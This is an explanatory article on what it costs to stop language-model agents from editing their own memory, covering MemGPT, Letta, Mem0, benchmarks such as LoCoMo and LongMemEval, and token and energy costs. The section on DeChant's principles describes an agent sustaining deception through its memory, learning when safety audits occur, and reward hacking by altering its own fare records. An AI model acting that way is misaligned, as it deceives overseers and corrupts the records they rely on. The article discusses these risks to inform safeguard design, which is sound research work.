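# What it costs to stop language-model agents from editing their own memory

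## What a write restriction is and how its cost is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, such as searching a website, reading the result and filling in a form. Many agents also keep notes that outlast a single conversation, and developers often let the agent write, correct and delete those notes itself. Some safety researchers consider this a risk and have proposed write restrictions, which are rules that let people or a fixed procedure decide what an agent remembers. These restrictions may make an agent safer, but they may also make it less useful. It is hard to tell how much less useful from published experiments, because most were designed to compare memory systems, not to test write restrictions.

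### A travel assistant with a memory

Suppose an assistant books trips for the same customer over a year. In March she asks for a flight to Lisbon. The model works from her request, the airline pages it opens and the record of its earlier steps. All of this sits in its context window, the text a model can read at once, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The Lisbon booking is one episode, meaning a bounded task or session after which the software clears the window. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the agent loses what it built up in the last one.

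So in June the customer would have to explain again that she likes aisle seats and refuses overnight flights. A memory store avoids this by keeping text outside the model and making it available later. In Anthropic's product, the store is a folder of documents that the agent opens with the same tools it uses for other files. There are two common ways to return the contents to the context window. Full replay gives the model the whole record of earlier episodes every time. Retrieval searches the store and gives the model only the entries that match, which uses fewer tokens but can miss an entry the model needs.

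Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, uses trip booking as an example of what agents change. A search engine hands its results to a person, who decides what to remember. An agent that does the booking has to settle at each step what to keep and what to discard. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the process as two equations:

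aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here π is the model's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The action a at step t depends on the input x, the current goals g, and what the reading function R retrieves from the memory M. The updating function U then computes the next memory state from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback o from the outside world and any reward r. A write restriction limits U and leaves R unchanged. Du points out that the two equations form a loop in which the agent's actions determine what it writes to memory, which then shapes its later actions, so a single bad entry can cause problems over many steps.

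### Who writes, with which operations, and when

Saying that an agent "may write" to its memory leaves open, among other things, who does the writing: the agent, another model, an ordinary program or a person. According to *Memory blocks (core memory)*, from the company Letta's documentation, agents can update their memory by default, but a developer can mark any part of it as read-only, after which only people and outside scripts can change it. Anthropic offers the same choice with the same default and enforces read-only access in the file system, so a write to a read-only store fails.

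A write restriction also has to specify which operations it covers. Anthropic's interface treats creating, updating and deleting an entry as separate operations. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same actions for a self-managing agent: add, update, delete and retrieve. The distinction matters because updates and deletions destroy information, while a new entry leaves the old ones in place, though a false new entry can still mislead. Anthropic reduces this difference by saving an unalterable copy of every version, normally for at least 30 days, so people can see and undo edits.

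Writes to memory also differ in timing: they can happen during an episode, while the agent is still pursuing a goal, or after the episode ends. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that runs afterward. A model reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The job never alters the original, and the developer can inspect the new store and discard it. Rewriting many records into fewer, more general ones is called consolidation.

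These choices give an ordered series of designs. The last column of the table shows what each design does when the customer, who asked for aisle seats in March, switches to window seats in September.

| Design | Who writes | Operations | When | After the switch to window seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nobody | None | Never | She has to repeat her preference on every trip |
| Human-curated store, read-only for the agent | People | All | Any time | The entry is wrong until someone corrects it |
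| Automatic log, append-only | A fixed program | Create | As events happen | Both requests are on file, and the agent must work out which is current |
| Separate curator | Another model, perhaps with human approval | All | Between episodes | The next consolidation replaces the old entry |
| Append-only notes | The acting agent | Create | During an episode | The agent adds a note, and the old one stays |
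| Self-editing memory | The acting agent | Create, update, delete | During an episode | The agent overwrites the old entry at once |

The order roughly follows how much power the acting agent has. A separate curator that can delete entries has more control over the store than an agent that can only add them. It is also unclear how separate a curator is when it runs on the same model as the agent. Developers can also choose an option between a ban and free access. Lam and colleagues would let the memory keep changing but check each change for consistency before it enters long-term storage.

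### DeChant's four principles

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) contains the clearest proposal for a restriction. Episodic memory is a psychological term for memory of particular events one took part in. DeChant argues that an agent with such a memory could plan better, but could also keep a deception going over a long period, since it would have a record of what it had done and told people. It might even learn when safety audits tend to happen. But a faithful record would also help people monitor the agent.

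DeChant therefore proposes four principles:

1. Users should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add or delete memories.
3. The memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. AI agents should not be able to edit the memories.

The reason for the fourth is accuracy, and in particular preventing a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. Suppose the travel company rewards its assistant for keeping fares low, and calculates the reward from the assistant's own records. The assistant could raise its reward by looking harder for cheap flights or by changing the fares in the record. If it cannot change the record, it has to look for cheaper flights.

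The principle leaves unclear how much an agent may influence its memories when they are created. DeChant accepts that memories must be "edited" at that point, and asks only that the agent leave them intact afterwards. That would allow an agent to write its own notes once and never revise them. But DeChant also says that the agent should not be able to add memories, which rules out such notes and suggests an automatic log. Something would have to compress that log, because DeChant expects raw recordings to be too bulky. If the agent's own model does the compressing, the agent influences the record as it is created, even if it can't change it later.

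The four principles concern records of events, which DeChant distinguishes from memory for general facts and for skills. DeChant does not say whether an agent with a protected log might also keep a notebook of its own, with lessons it has drawn or preferences it has noticed. A ban that covers the notebook is much stricter than one that covers only the log, and probably reduces the agent's usefulness more. DeChant lists a possible trade-off between safety and usefulness as a question for research.

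### Capability cost

The nearest existing measure is the "performance tax" that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, defines in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and a more aligned one scores a lower Z′, the tax is the difference. Leike also defines the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs to get back to Z. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. Leike worried that companies in a competitive market could not accept a large tax.

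For write restrictions it helps to compare the best available designs instead of two particular systems. The capability cost of a restriction at budget B is

C(B) = (best score of any design that costs at most B) − (best score of any permitted design that costs at most B)

The budget has to include the tokens the model reads, the calls it makes to write and tidy the memory store, and the wages of anyone who curates it. The score measures only usefulness, so any safety the restriction provides has to be weighed separately against the cost.

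Defined this way, the cost cannot be negative. Every design permitted under the restriction is also available without it, so lifting the restriction can only give a developer more designs to choose from. This holds for the best design, but a given model may not benefit from a tool for editing its notes, since it may delete things it later needs.

An example shows how much a measurement can differ from the true figure. Suppose the travel company forbids its assistant to write to the store but allows automatic logs and human curators. The company tries seven designs on the same 100 requests.

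| Design | Permitted? | Yearly cost per customer | Requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Yes | $1 | 40 |
| Log with keyword search | Yes | $2 | 70 |
| Log with better search | Yes | $5 | 78 |
| Customer profile that a clerk maintains | Yes | $9 | 74 |
| Self-editing notes, model without special training | No | $6 | 72 |
| Self-editing notes, model trained for the job | No | $9 | 83 |
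| Full replay of the log | Yes | $30 | 85 |

With a budget of $10, the best design overall scores 83 and the best permitted design scores 78, so the ban lowers the best available score by 5 points. A researcher who compared the trained self-editor with keyword search would report a loss of 13 points. Another who compared the untrained self-editor with the better search would report a gain of 6, and might conclude that the ban improves the assistant. The loss also depends on the budget. It is zero at $5, because the company cannot afford either self-editor, and at $30, because full replay outscores them both. In Leike's terms, matching the trained self-editor with a permitted design takes more than three times the money.

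A negative gap means that the self-editing design tested was not the best choice. In *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept a scratchpad of up to 4,096 tokens about a user's past chats and overwrote facts that had gone out of date. It answered 42% of questions correctly, against 47% for plain retrieval from the unedited transcripts. The true gap was probably larger, since the scratchpad was tested on only the first 100 of the 500 questions. On the 70 questions given to both designs about a single fact the user had mentioned, the scratchpad scored 59% and retrieval 76%. For a developer choosing between those two designs, the restriction costs nothing. But the result is little guide to what a better model with a larger scratchpad could do.

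### What can distort a comparison

Nobody can test every design, so any estimate of how much a write restriction reduces an agent's capability has to come from comparing a few. The comparison is informative only if the designs differ in who may write to memory and in little else, which is rare.

The choice of model can reverse a result. Wang compared full replay with retrieval by giving three models questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark built on long chat histories. The two methods were about equal with GPT-4o-mini. With full replay, Gemini 2.5 Flash did 14 points better and Claude Sonnet did 31 points worse, largely because Claude Sonnet claimed in 188 of 300 cases that the information was not there. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) found something similar with newer models on a conversation from LoCoMo, another long-conversation benchmark. It compared full replay with Mem0, a widely used system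 that extracts and stores facts from conversations. Mem0 scored 78% to full replay's 74% with GPT-4o-mini, and 80% to its 92% with GPT-6 Luna. Both scored 95% with Claude Opus 5.5. Peng ran each combination once on a single conversation, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 12-point gap is harder to dismiss.

Search methods cause as much trouble. Retrieval systems often rely on an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. On 88 questions, Mem0 scored 73%, while Wang's plain retrieval scored 61% with one embedding model and 74% with another, with nothing else in the retrieval system changed. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested every combination of three ways of writing to a store and three ways of searching it. Average accuracy ranged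 from 57% to 77% depending on the search method, but by only about six points depending on the way of writing.

That seems to suggest that writing hardly matters, but I would be careless to stop there.

Yuan and colleagues counted a failure as a search failure even when the necessary detail was never in the store, so their method cannot isolate what was lost in writing. *WhenLoss* (2026) separates writing losses from search losses by testing a model with the relevant evidence, then with the complete store, then with only the retrieved entries. On LongMemEval, most of its six baseline systems lost more during writing than during search.

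Memory methods seldom have equal budgets. In Wang's test, Mem0 needed more than 1,000 model calls to process one user's history, at about 50 times the cost of preparing it for plain retrieval. In Peng's test with Claude Opus 5.5, building the Mem0 store cost $25.88, while answering all 152 questions by full replay cost $17.84. Each question was cheaper once the store existed, but it would have taken 596 questions to recover the cost of building it. The capability cost may therefore differ between a customer who books twice a year and one who books every week.

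Sometimes the designs receive different information. Peng's best performer was Pi, a coding agent that searched the raw conversation file with its own tools. With Claude Opus 5.5 it scored 99%, against 95% for full replay. But the file included photo captions that the full-replay model never received. On the 88 questions that did not depend on photos, the two differed by one answer.

The acting agent often does not write the memory it uses. In Peng's experiments, Mem0 and Zep (which stores facts as a graph) filled their stores by a set procedure before any question arrived. Many write restrictions would allow that, so a high score for either system is not evidence that a ban on self-editing would lower performance. The reader's score also depends on how good the writing model is. GPT-4o-mini scored 78% with the Mem0 store it had written and 89% with the one Claude Opus 5.5 had written. Claude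 Opus 5.5 scored 87% with its own Zep graph and only 45% with GPT-4o-mini's.

Taking a memory tool away from an agent is different from designing an agent to work without one. *SWE-MeM* (2026) covers coding agents trained to manage their own working memory. When the researchers removed the memory tool from their smaller model and gave it a much larger context window instead, the share of problems it solved fell from 43.4% to 37.6%. That drop would be a poor estimate of the capability lost to a write restriction, because the model had learned to depend on the tool. A fairer comparison would train a second model just as thoroughly under the restriction.

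## How self-editing memory works and what replaces it

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, enough for roughly 140 chat messages. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) works around this limit with a technique from operating systems, which make a computer's working memory seem larger by moving data to and from the disk. The system moves text between the context window and outside storage, and the model controls much of this movement by calling tools.

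### MemGPT step by step

MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. The system instructions, which the model cannot change, explain the memory tools. The core memory is a block of limited size for key facts about the user and the character the agent plays. It is always visible, and the model can change it only through tool calls. The third part is a queue of recent messages that starts with a summary of older ones that no longer fit.

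Outside the window are two searchable stores. Recall storage holds the messages of the conversation, which the software saves automatically. Archival storage holds texts of any length that the model has chosen to keep. In a long conversation, the parts work together like this:

1. The software adds each new message to the queue and saves a copy in recall storage.
2. When the window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning into the queue.
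3. The model can respond by calling tools that copy important details into core memory or archival storage. It might replace "prefers aisle seats" with "prefers window seats".
4. The software checks each call, runs it and returns the result, including any error, such as a message that core memory is full.
5. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth. It then generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.
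6. If the model later needs a removed message, it can search recall storage and page through the results.

The model can also attach a flag to a call to get another turn immediately, so it can run several searches or edits before it replies.

The removed messages stay in recall storage indefinitely, so an edit can erase an entry in core memory but not the conversation it came from. A ban on self-editing would remove the third step and keep the search in the sixth.

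Most of MemGPT's published gains depended on that search. In a test with questions about earlier chats, GPT-4 got 32.1% right on its own and 92.5% as part of MemGPT. But GPT-4 on its own saw only a summary of those chats, while MemGPT could search the full text. The researchers didn't test MemGPT with its search tools but without its editing tools, so the results don't show how much editing contributed. Their document tests also relied on search, through material they had loaded in advance.

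Core memory mattered more when the agent had to open a new chat with a remark that drew on earlier ones. Packer and colleagues considered the facts stored there key to a good opening. That makes sense because an agent that speaks first has no question to search with, so it helps to have a few facts about the user always in its context. A person or a separate program could also write those facts.

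### From memory tools to files

Packer and Wooders later founded Letta, which now uses "MemGPT" for the design and "Letta" for the software that developers build on. According to Letta's *Agent memory & architecture*, an earlier version of that software gave the agent separate tools to insert text into a block of core memory, replace a passage or rewrite the whole block.

In April 2025 Letta took those tools away from the agent that talks to the user. Its *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) describes two agents, one that holds the conversation and can search the outside stores, and another that edits core memory in the background. Letta said that editing during a conversation slowed the agent down, that handling memory alongside other tools could make it less reliable, and that notes made bit by bit became disorganized. The background agent could also run on a larger, slower model. Letta did not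 cite safety as a reason, but the result is close to the separate curator that a write restriction might require. To support the change, the announcement reports results on mathematics problems but does not compare the two memory designs.

Letta has since rebuilt its memory system again, and the acting agent can once more edit its own memory. According to Letta's *MemFS*, each agent's memory is now a folder of text files under git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Files at the top level go into the prompt on every turn, as core memory did. Other files stay out of the prompt until the agent opens them, and index files help it find the right one. The agent edits all these files with ordinary file tools. Letta's *Context Repositories* adds that the agent can write scripts to change many files at once. Git records every saved edit, so earlier versions remain available. The search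 for past conversations is separate from the folder.

Background agents still do part of the memory work. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, they review recent conversations after a set number of user messages or when the software condenses a full context window. For larger cleanups, another agent backs up the memory folder, merges duplicates and reorganizes everything into 15 to 25 files.

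Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simpler set of note files. The model gets a directory and six commands: view, create, replace text, insert text, delete and rename. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress, because the context window may be cleared at any moment. If the travel customer now wants window seats, the model opens her preferences file and sends a replacement command with the old and new wording. The command fails if the old wording is missing or appears more than once.

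The model only requests these operations and the developer's program carries them out, so a write restriction is easy to add. A program that accepts only the view command gives the agent a read-only store. If the program also lets the agent create new files but never overwrite existing ones, the store is append-only. But the automatic instruction to record progress would still be in the prompt, so an agent with a read-only store might waste tokens on writes that fail.

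### Mem0's fixed pipeline

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also adds, changes and deletes entries, but a fixed series of model calls does this instead of the acting agent. The calls run on each new pair of messages, usually one from the user and the reply.

The first call extracts facts. A model, GPT-4o-mini in the published tests, reads the new pair together with the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation. It then lists anything worth keeping. For each fact on the list, the software finds the ten most similar entries in the store by comparing embeddings. It gives these to the model along with the new fact, and the model chooses one of four operations:

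| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example from the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No entry covers the fact | The customer mentions a nut allergy for the first time |
| Update | The fact adds detail to an entry | "Likes aisle seats" becomes "likes aisle seats near the front" |
| Delete | The fact contradicts an entry | "Likes aisle seats" goes when she switches to window seats |
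| Nothing | The store needs no change | She asks for a window seat again |

A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph of people, places and things with labeled links between them. It marks an outdated link as invalid instead of removing it, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Mem0, in which a model extracts facts at points the software has fixed in advance, from systems in which writing is part of the agent's own decision-making, such as Letta and A-Mem, which keeps a network of linked notes. Results for Mem0 therefore do not measure self-editing in the strict sense. Even if Mem0 does worse than plain search, an agent that chose its own notes to suit its task might do better. A rule that stops only the acting agent from writing would still permit Mem0. A strict append-only rule would exclude Mem0's 2025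 pipeline but not its 2026 version, which only adds entries.

### The permitted designs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split the updating of a memory into two operations:

M′ = F(Mₜ, φₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = E(M′)

Self-editing memory involves two steps. Formation turns new material, such as a tool's output or a plan, into candidate memory entries, and evolution then merges, corrects or discards entries. MemGPT's agent and Mem0's pipeline do both. The alternatives either skip evolution or have people do both steps.

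**Full replay** has the simplest form of F, which adds every event to a log, and has no E. Nothing is lost in writing, and no search can miss anything, but the model has to read the whole, growing log for every question. Chhikara and colleagues found that with conversations averaging 26,000 tokens, the typical answer took 9.9 seconds by full replay and 0.7 seconds with Mem0. Providers can reuse their computations for text they have recently processed, and OpenAI and Anthropic charge 90% less for such tokens, according to *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026). This reuse does not help once the log is longer than the context window.

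**Retrieval over an untouched log** starts with the same record. A program cuts it into pieces and indexes them to find those that match each question. The index may list words, which requires no model, or hold an embedding of each piece. The developer chooses how long the pieces are and how many to return, and these choices can skew a comparison. Chhikara and colleagues tried lengths from 128 to 8,192 tokens but never returned more than two pieces. Their best setting, two pieces of 256 tokens, scored 61%, against 67% for Mem0. The model read about 512 tokens in that setting, while Mem0 supplied 1,764. An agent can also search several times with different wording, as MemGPT does, and a write restriction would not prevent that.

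**Append-only extraction** uses a model to turn the log into shorter entries and never revises them. HippoRAG v2, one of the systems Omri and colleagues tested, extracts facts from each passage and links them in a graph that also contains the original passages. The software doesn't need to check every new fact against the old ones, but the agent has to work out which of two conflicting entries is current.

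**Human-written files** require people's time instead of model calls. Letta's *Shared memory* gives company policies as an example of a block that agents can read but not change. It also shows a scheduled program copying customer records from a company's database into memory. People may already maintain those records for other reasons. A developer can also combine designs. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a read-only store for a whole organization alongside per-user stores that agents can edit.

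### What editing can add to a complete log

Suppose the log contains everything the agent has seen and done, and a model produces an edited memory from it. The memory then contains no information about the customer that the log lacks. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; L)

Here A is the correct answer to a future question, L is the log and M is the memory made from it. I measures how much one of them reveals about another. Editing can preserve what the log reveals about the answer or lose some of it, but cannot add to it.

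This limit applies to what an ideal reader could work out. Real models have limited context windows, make mistakes, and use compute for every token they read, so an edited memory can still be more useful than the log in three ways.

Storing extracted facts can reduce how much text the model has to read. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests, conversations averaged 101,601 tokens, while Mem0 gave the model about 1,046 tokens of extracted facts per question.

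An agent that edits its own memory can settle conflicts in advance. If a user has made two conflicting seat requests and the memory contains only "prefers window seats", the model does not have to find both requests and compare their dates every time it books a flight. However, the model may have settled the conflict wrongly when it edited the memory.

It can also do an inference once instead of repeating it for every question. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics problems that they split into background information and a question. Without seeing the question, a model first rewrote the background to add inferences that might be useful. With the rewritten background, models needed about a fifth as many tokens to answer with the same accuracy. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to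 2.5. That figure assumes tokens cost ten times as much while a user is waiting, so part of the saving comes from doing work when tokens are cheaper. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background. At the highest token limits, models did slightly better with the original text on the simpler set of problems.

None of these benefits requires the acting agent to do the writing, or anyone to delete the original. A separate process could write a summary and store it alongside the unedited log. But the acting agent can write a note in the middle of a task about whatever it needs at that point.

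The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the log is complete. Suppose the travel assistant finds that an airline adds a baggage fee on its last booking page, and makes a note of it. If the software logs only the chat with the customer and not the web pages, the note is the only record of the fee. A note can also be the only record of a conclusion the model reached in reasoning that the software did not save, or of a conversation that a company deleted for privacy.

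The other condition is that the search finds the relevant messages. If the customer once wrote that her knees hurt when she couldn't get up during a flight, a search for "seat preference" could miss the message. An entry that reads "prefers aisle seats because of knee pain" would be much easier to find. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that software retrieved relevant entries more accurately from extracted facts than from the original dialogue, but that the facts lost 14.5% more of the content of the correct answers. Keeping both would let a developer search the facts and then read the dialogue behind them.

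Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit give examples of what gets lost. Asked how many days had passed between visits to two museums, the model with Mem0 answered zero, because the store recorded an interest in art but not the dates. Asked about a previous job, it said the user had managed interns, when the user had been a marketing specialist. In the third example, the user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still contained the old number. With full replay, the model answered all three correctly. The tests used GPT-5-nano, a small model, at low reasoning effort to extract facts, and a better model would probably have kept more. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 memory systems in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* and found that each layer of compression, summarizing or fact extraction discarded information.

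### When consolidation pays for itself

How much the saved reading is worth depends on how often anyone uses the memory. Suppose the travel company has a business client whose log has reached 2 million tokens. For each query, a search of the log gives the model 7,000 tokens to read, while a consolidated memory gives it 1,000. The memory saves 6,000 tokens per query, but a model first has to read the entire log to produce it. The number of queries needed to recover that cost is

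2,000,000 ÷ (7,000 − 1,000) ≈ 333

A client who makes ten requests a week would reach this point in about eight months.

This sum counts only the tokens a model reads, and assumes it reads the log once. A pipeline like Mem0 reads some text repeatedly and also writes. Across 500 conversations, the extraction model in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests read about 2.4 tokens for every token of the log and produced about 0.8. It was also cheaper per token than the model that answered the questions. At their prices, extracting facts from a 2-million-token log would cost about $0.86, and reading 6,000 fewer tokens would save about $0.0015 per query, so the two would break even after about 570 queries. Searching the raw log instead would require indexing it, but creating embeddings for 2 million tokens would cost only around $0.04.

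Their own break-even point was only about ten queries because they compared Mem0 with full replay of a 100,000-token log. For one query, Mem0 cost $0.0450 and full replay cost $0.0265. By the tenth query, the totals were $0.0568 for Mem0 and $0.0588 for full replay. A developer barred from consolidating memory can use search instead of full replay, so relying on the ten-query figure would overstate the cost of such a rule.

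If the company rebuilt the client's memory from the whole log every month, each rebuild would use 2 million tokens and save about 260,000 tokens of reading before the next one. Updating only the affected entries avoids this, and Zhou and colleagues found it more cost-efficient than reorganizing the whole store. These figures also leave out the cost of errors. One flight booked on the wrong date, because of a bad entry or a failed search, could cost more than years of token savings.

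### Measured costs

Omri and colleagues measured the resources that memory systems use, from building the store to answering questions. Their test used 300 questions and five chat histories totaling 1.8 million tokens, close to the size of the log in the example. The same model, Qwen3-32B, did the writing and answering on a single graphics processor. BM25, the first system in the table, is a standard keyword search method.

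| System | How it writes | Correct answers | Model calls | Energy (kJ) | Energy per correct answer (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Indexes the raw log by keyword | 47% | 300 | 582 | 4 |
| Embedding search | Indexes the raw log by meaning | 40% | 610 | 495 | 4 |
| HippoRAG v2 | Extracts facts, append-only | 44% | 2,743 | 1,339 | 10 |
| Mem0 | Fixed pipeline adds, updates and deletes | 32% | 4,538 | 4,878 | 51 |
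| A-Mem | Adds notes and revises related ones | 43% | 19,230 | 14,864 | 116 |
| Letta | Agent edits through tools | 28% | 18,394 | 15,429 | 186 |

Letta used about 26 times as much energy as keyword search, mostly before anyone had asked a question. In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that highly structured systems took far longer to build than simple ones but were not consistently more accurate.

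The accuracy figures are a weaker guide to what self-editing can achieve. Qwen3-32B is a fairly small model, and the researchers turned off its extended reasoning. They also limited Letta's tool calls, because local models sometimes made hundreds of duplicate calls. The Letta design they tested was the older one, which uses memory blocks instead of files. A stronger model, or one trained with reinforcement learning to manage its memory, might do much better. The search systems also probably gave the model more text to work with, because every system could return up to ten entries and a piece of raw log is usually much longer than an extracted fact.

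Mem0's advantage was speed once its store was built. In a broader set of tests with GPT-4o-mini, it took about 2.2 seconds per query, against 7.4 for keyword search. But writing to the store can cause delays. When Omri and colleagues simulated new sessions arriving every five seconds, Mem0 took around ten seconds to process each one, while keyword search took about a thousandth of a second. As a result, some questions ran against a Mem0 store that was missing the latest session. An agent that works continuously might notice this delay, though a traveler who returns after a week would not.

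The gap in token use also widens as the history grows. As one user's history went from 64,000 to about a million tokens, the token use of Letta and A-Mem grew faster than the history, because the model searched and reassessed a larger store for each new piece of text before it wrote anything. Letta's use rose especially steeply after 256,000 tokens.

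## Recalling past conversations

The simplest job for a memory store is to help an agent answer questions about the past. The travel customer might ask which hotel she liked in Lisbon, or how many trips she has taken since March. Researchers have tested this job more than any other, mostly with the benchmarks LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM. In most of these tests, systems that rewrite the record of a conversation have performed little or no better than systems that leave it unchanged and search it well.

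### What the benchmarks ask

LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations, each between two fictional people. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), language models played the characters using personas and timelines of events, and people then corrected inconsistencies. *AMA* (2026) puts the average conversation at 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens, though Chhikara and colleagues counted 26,000. Most researchers use 1,540 of its questions. Of these, 841 ask for a single fact, 282 ask the model to combine facts from several places, 321 concern dates or the order of events, and 96 also require general knowledge. They usually leave out a fifth category, trick questions that the conversation does not answer.

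LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in the standard version, LongMemEval-S, and much longer in a version called M. Some questions are about facts that changed during the history. Others have no answer in the history, so the model should say it doesn't know.

BEAM contains conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Its smallest version, BEAM-100K, has 20 questions about each of 20 conversations. The questions test ten abilities, including summarizing, putting events in order and noticing contradictions.

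Another language model usually grades the answers on all three benchmarks. On LoCoMo and LongMemEval, it compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. On BEAM, it checks the answer against several criteria and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The choice of judge can change the score a lot. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) graded one system on BEAM's million-token version with two judges. The average score was 63% with GPT-4o-mini and 74% with GPT-6 Sol.

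LoCoMo is commonly graded by a judge instructed to be generous and accept any answer that touches on the same topic as the reference. Penfield Labs, in *We audited LoCoMo*, reported 99 errors in the answer key (6.4%) and found that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Because of the errors in the key, a system that got everything right would score only about 94% with a strict judge, so small differences between scores above 90% mean very little.

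### The dispute over Mem0's 2025 results

In tests that Chhikara and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on LoCoMo when it was given the whole conversation (72.9%) than when it used the graph version of Mem0 (68.4%) or standard Mem0 (66.9%). They presented Mem0 as the most accurate memory system on LoCoMo, and it used less time and fewer tokens than replaying the whole conversation.

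Zep, a competing company whose product scored 66.0% in the same test, argued in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0's researchers had set up its software incorrectly. According to Zep, they had labeled both speakers as users, although the software expected one user and one assistant, and had put dates in the text of messages instead of in the field meant for them. They had also run searches one after another, which made Zep look slower. Zep's own run scored 75.1%. The company also criticized LoCoMo because its conversations fit in a modern context window, it does not test whether a system keeps up with changing facts, and some of its questions are ambiguous or name the wrong speaker.

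Zep first published a score of 84%, but Mem0's co-founder Deshraj Yadav replied that this figure included the trick questions, which both companies were supposed to leave out. His corrected figure was 58.4%. Zep has acknowledged an error in its first calculation but stands by 75.1%. According to Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page from another competitor, Mem0 accused Zep of misconfiguration in turn. The same page cites a user who ran Mem0's public test code and got a score of about 20%.

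It is hard to say who was right. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results from the developers of a third system, Nemori, who scored Zep at 58.5%, Mem0 at 61.3% and full replay at 72.3%. Zep more recently claimed 94.7%, according to a leaderboard from Mem0 (2026). These tests used different models and settings, but a range from 58% to 95% for one product shows that a single published score is weak evidence of how well a system works. Full replay leaves a tester fewer choices, and its two scores with GPT-4o-mini were nearly identical.

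Bao and colleagues also noticed that Mem0's 2025 scores for each question type, weighted by the number of questions, average 62.1%, not the reported overall score of 66.9%. The average would match the overall score if the names of three question types were mixed up in the paper, so the error is probably in the breakdown rather than the overall score.

Letta had a different complaint, about the MemGPT scores in Mem0's paper. It wrote in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) that its researchers could find no way to load LoCoMo's conversations into MemGPT without substantially rewriting the code, and that Mem0 had not replied when asked for an explanation. Mem0 may never have run MemGPT. Chhikara and colleagues list it among methods with earlier LoCoMo results, and they report only how many words its answers shared with the reference answers, not a judge's verdict. Either way, Mem0's comparison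 contains no reliable measurement of an agent that edits its own memory.

### Letta's file-search test

Letta ran its own test in August 2025. It put LoCoMo's conversations into files, which its software automatically split up and embedded for searching. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini and could search by meaning, search for exact text and submit an answer. Letta considered GPT-4o mini a weak model, so it required the agent to start with a search by meaning. The agent then chose its own search terms and could keep searching until it was ready to answer. The agent scored 74.0% on LoCoMo.

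Letta builds its products around agents that edit their own memory, but the agent that got this score could only read an unedited transcript. The score was higher than the 68.5% that Letta quoted for Mem0's best version. Letta attributed its agent's result to two things: an agent can reword a failed search, and models get a lot of practice with file tools when developers train them to write code.

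Letta compared its score with Mem0's published score without rerunning Mem0. Scores for the same product vary so much that a lead of five or six points is not conclusive. Letta also argued that LoCoMo mainly tests retrieval, and that long tasks better test how well an agent manages its memory.

A year later, *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) took the idea further with a system called ReFind. The agent can run up to four rounds of keyword searches, limit them to a range of dates and skip sessions it has already seen. Each result comes with the two turns before it and the two after. The agent copies useful passages into notes that it uses only for the current question, and the archive stays unchanged.

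ReFind averaged 58.2% on about 2,800 questions with GPT-4o-mini. MemGPT averaged 28.0% and Mem0 25.1%, but those figures came from an earlier study and may reflect older versions or poor settings. A single keyword search, which averaged 48.8%, is a more informative comparison. Better control over searching added about nine points to that score without any lasting notes.

### Mem0 stops editing

In April 2026 Mem0 stopped its software from updating or deleting memory entries. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a new pipeline in which one model call extracts facts and adds them to the store. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both locations.

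The company's reason was that overwriting had destroyed context. An assistant that knows only the current city cannot tell which neighborhood a user means by "your old neighborhood", to use Mem0's example. Mem0 reported large improvements with the new version, which gives the model just under 7,000 tokens per question:

| Benchmark | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 71.4% | 92.5% |
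| LongMemEval | 67.8% | 94.4% |

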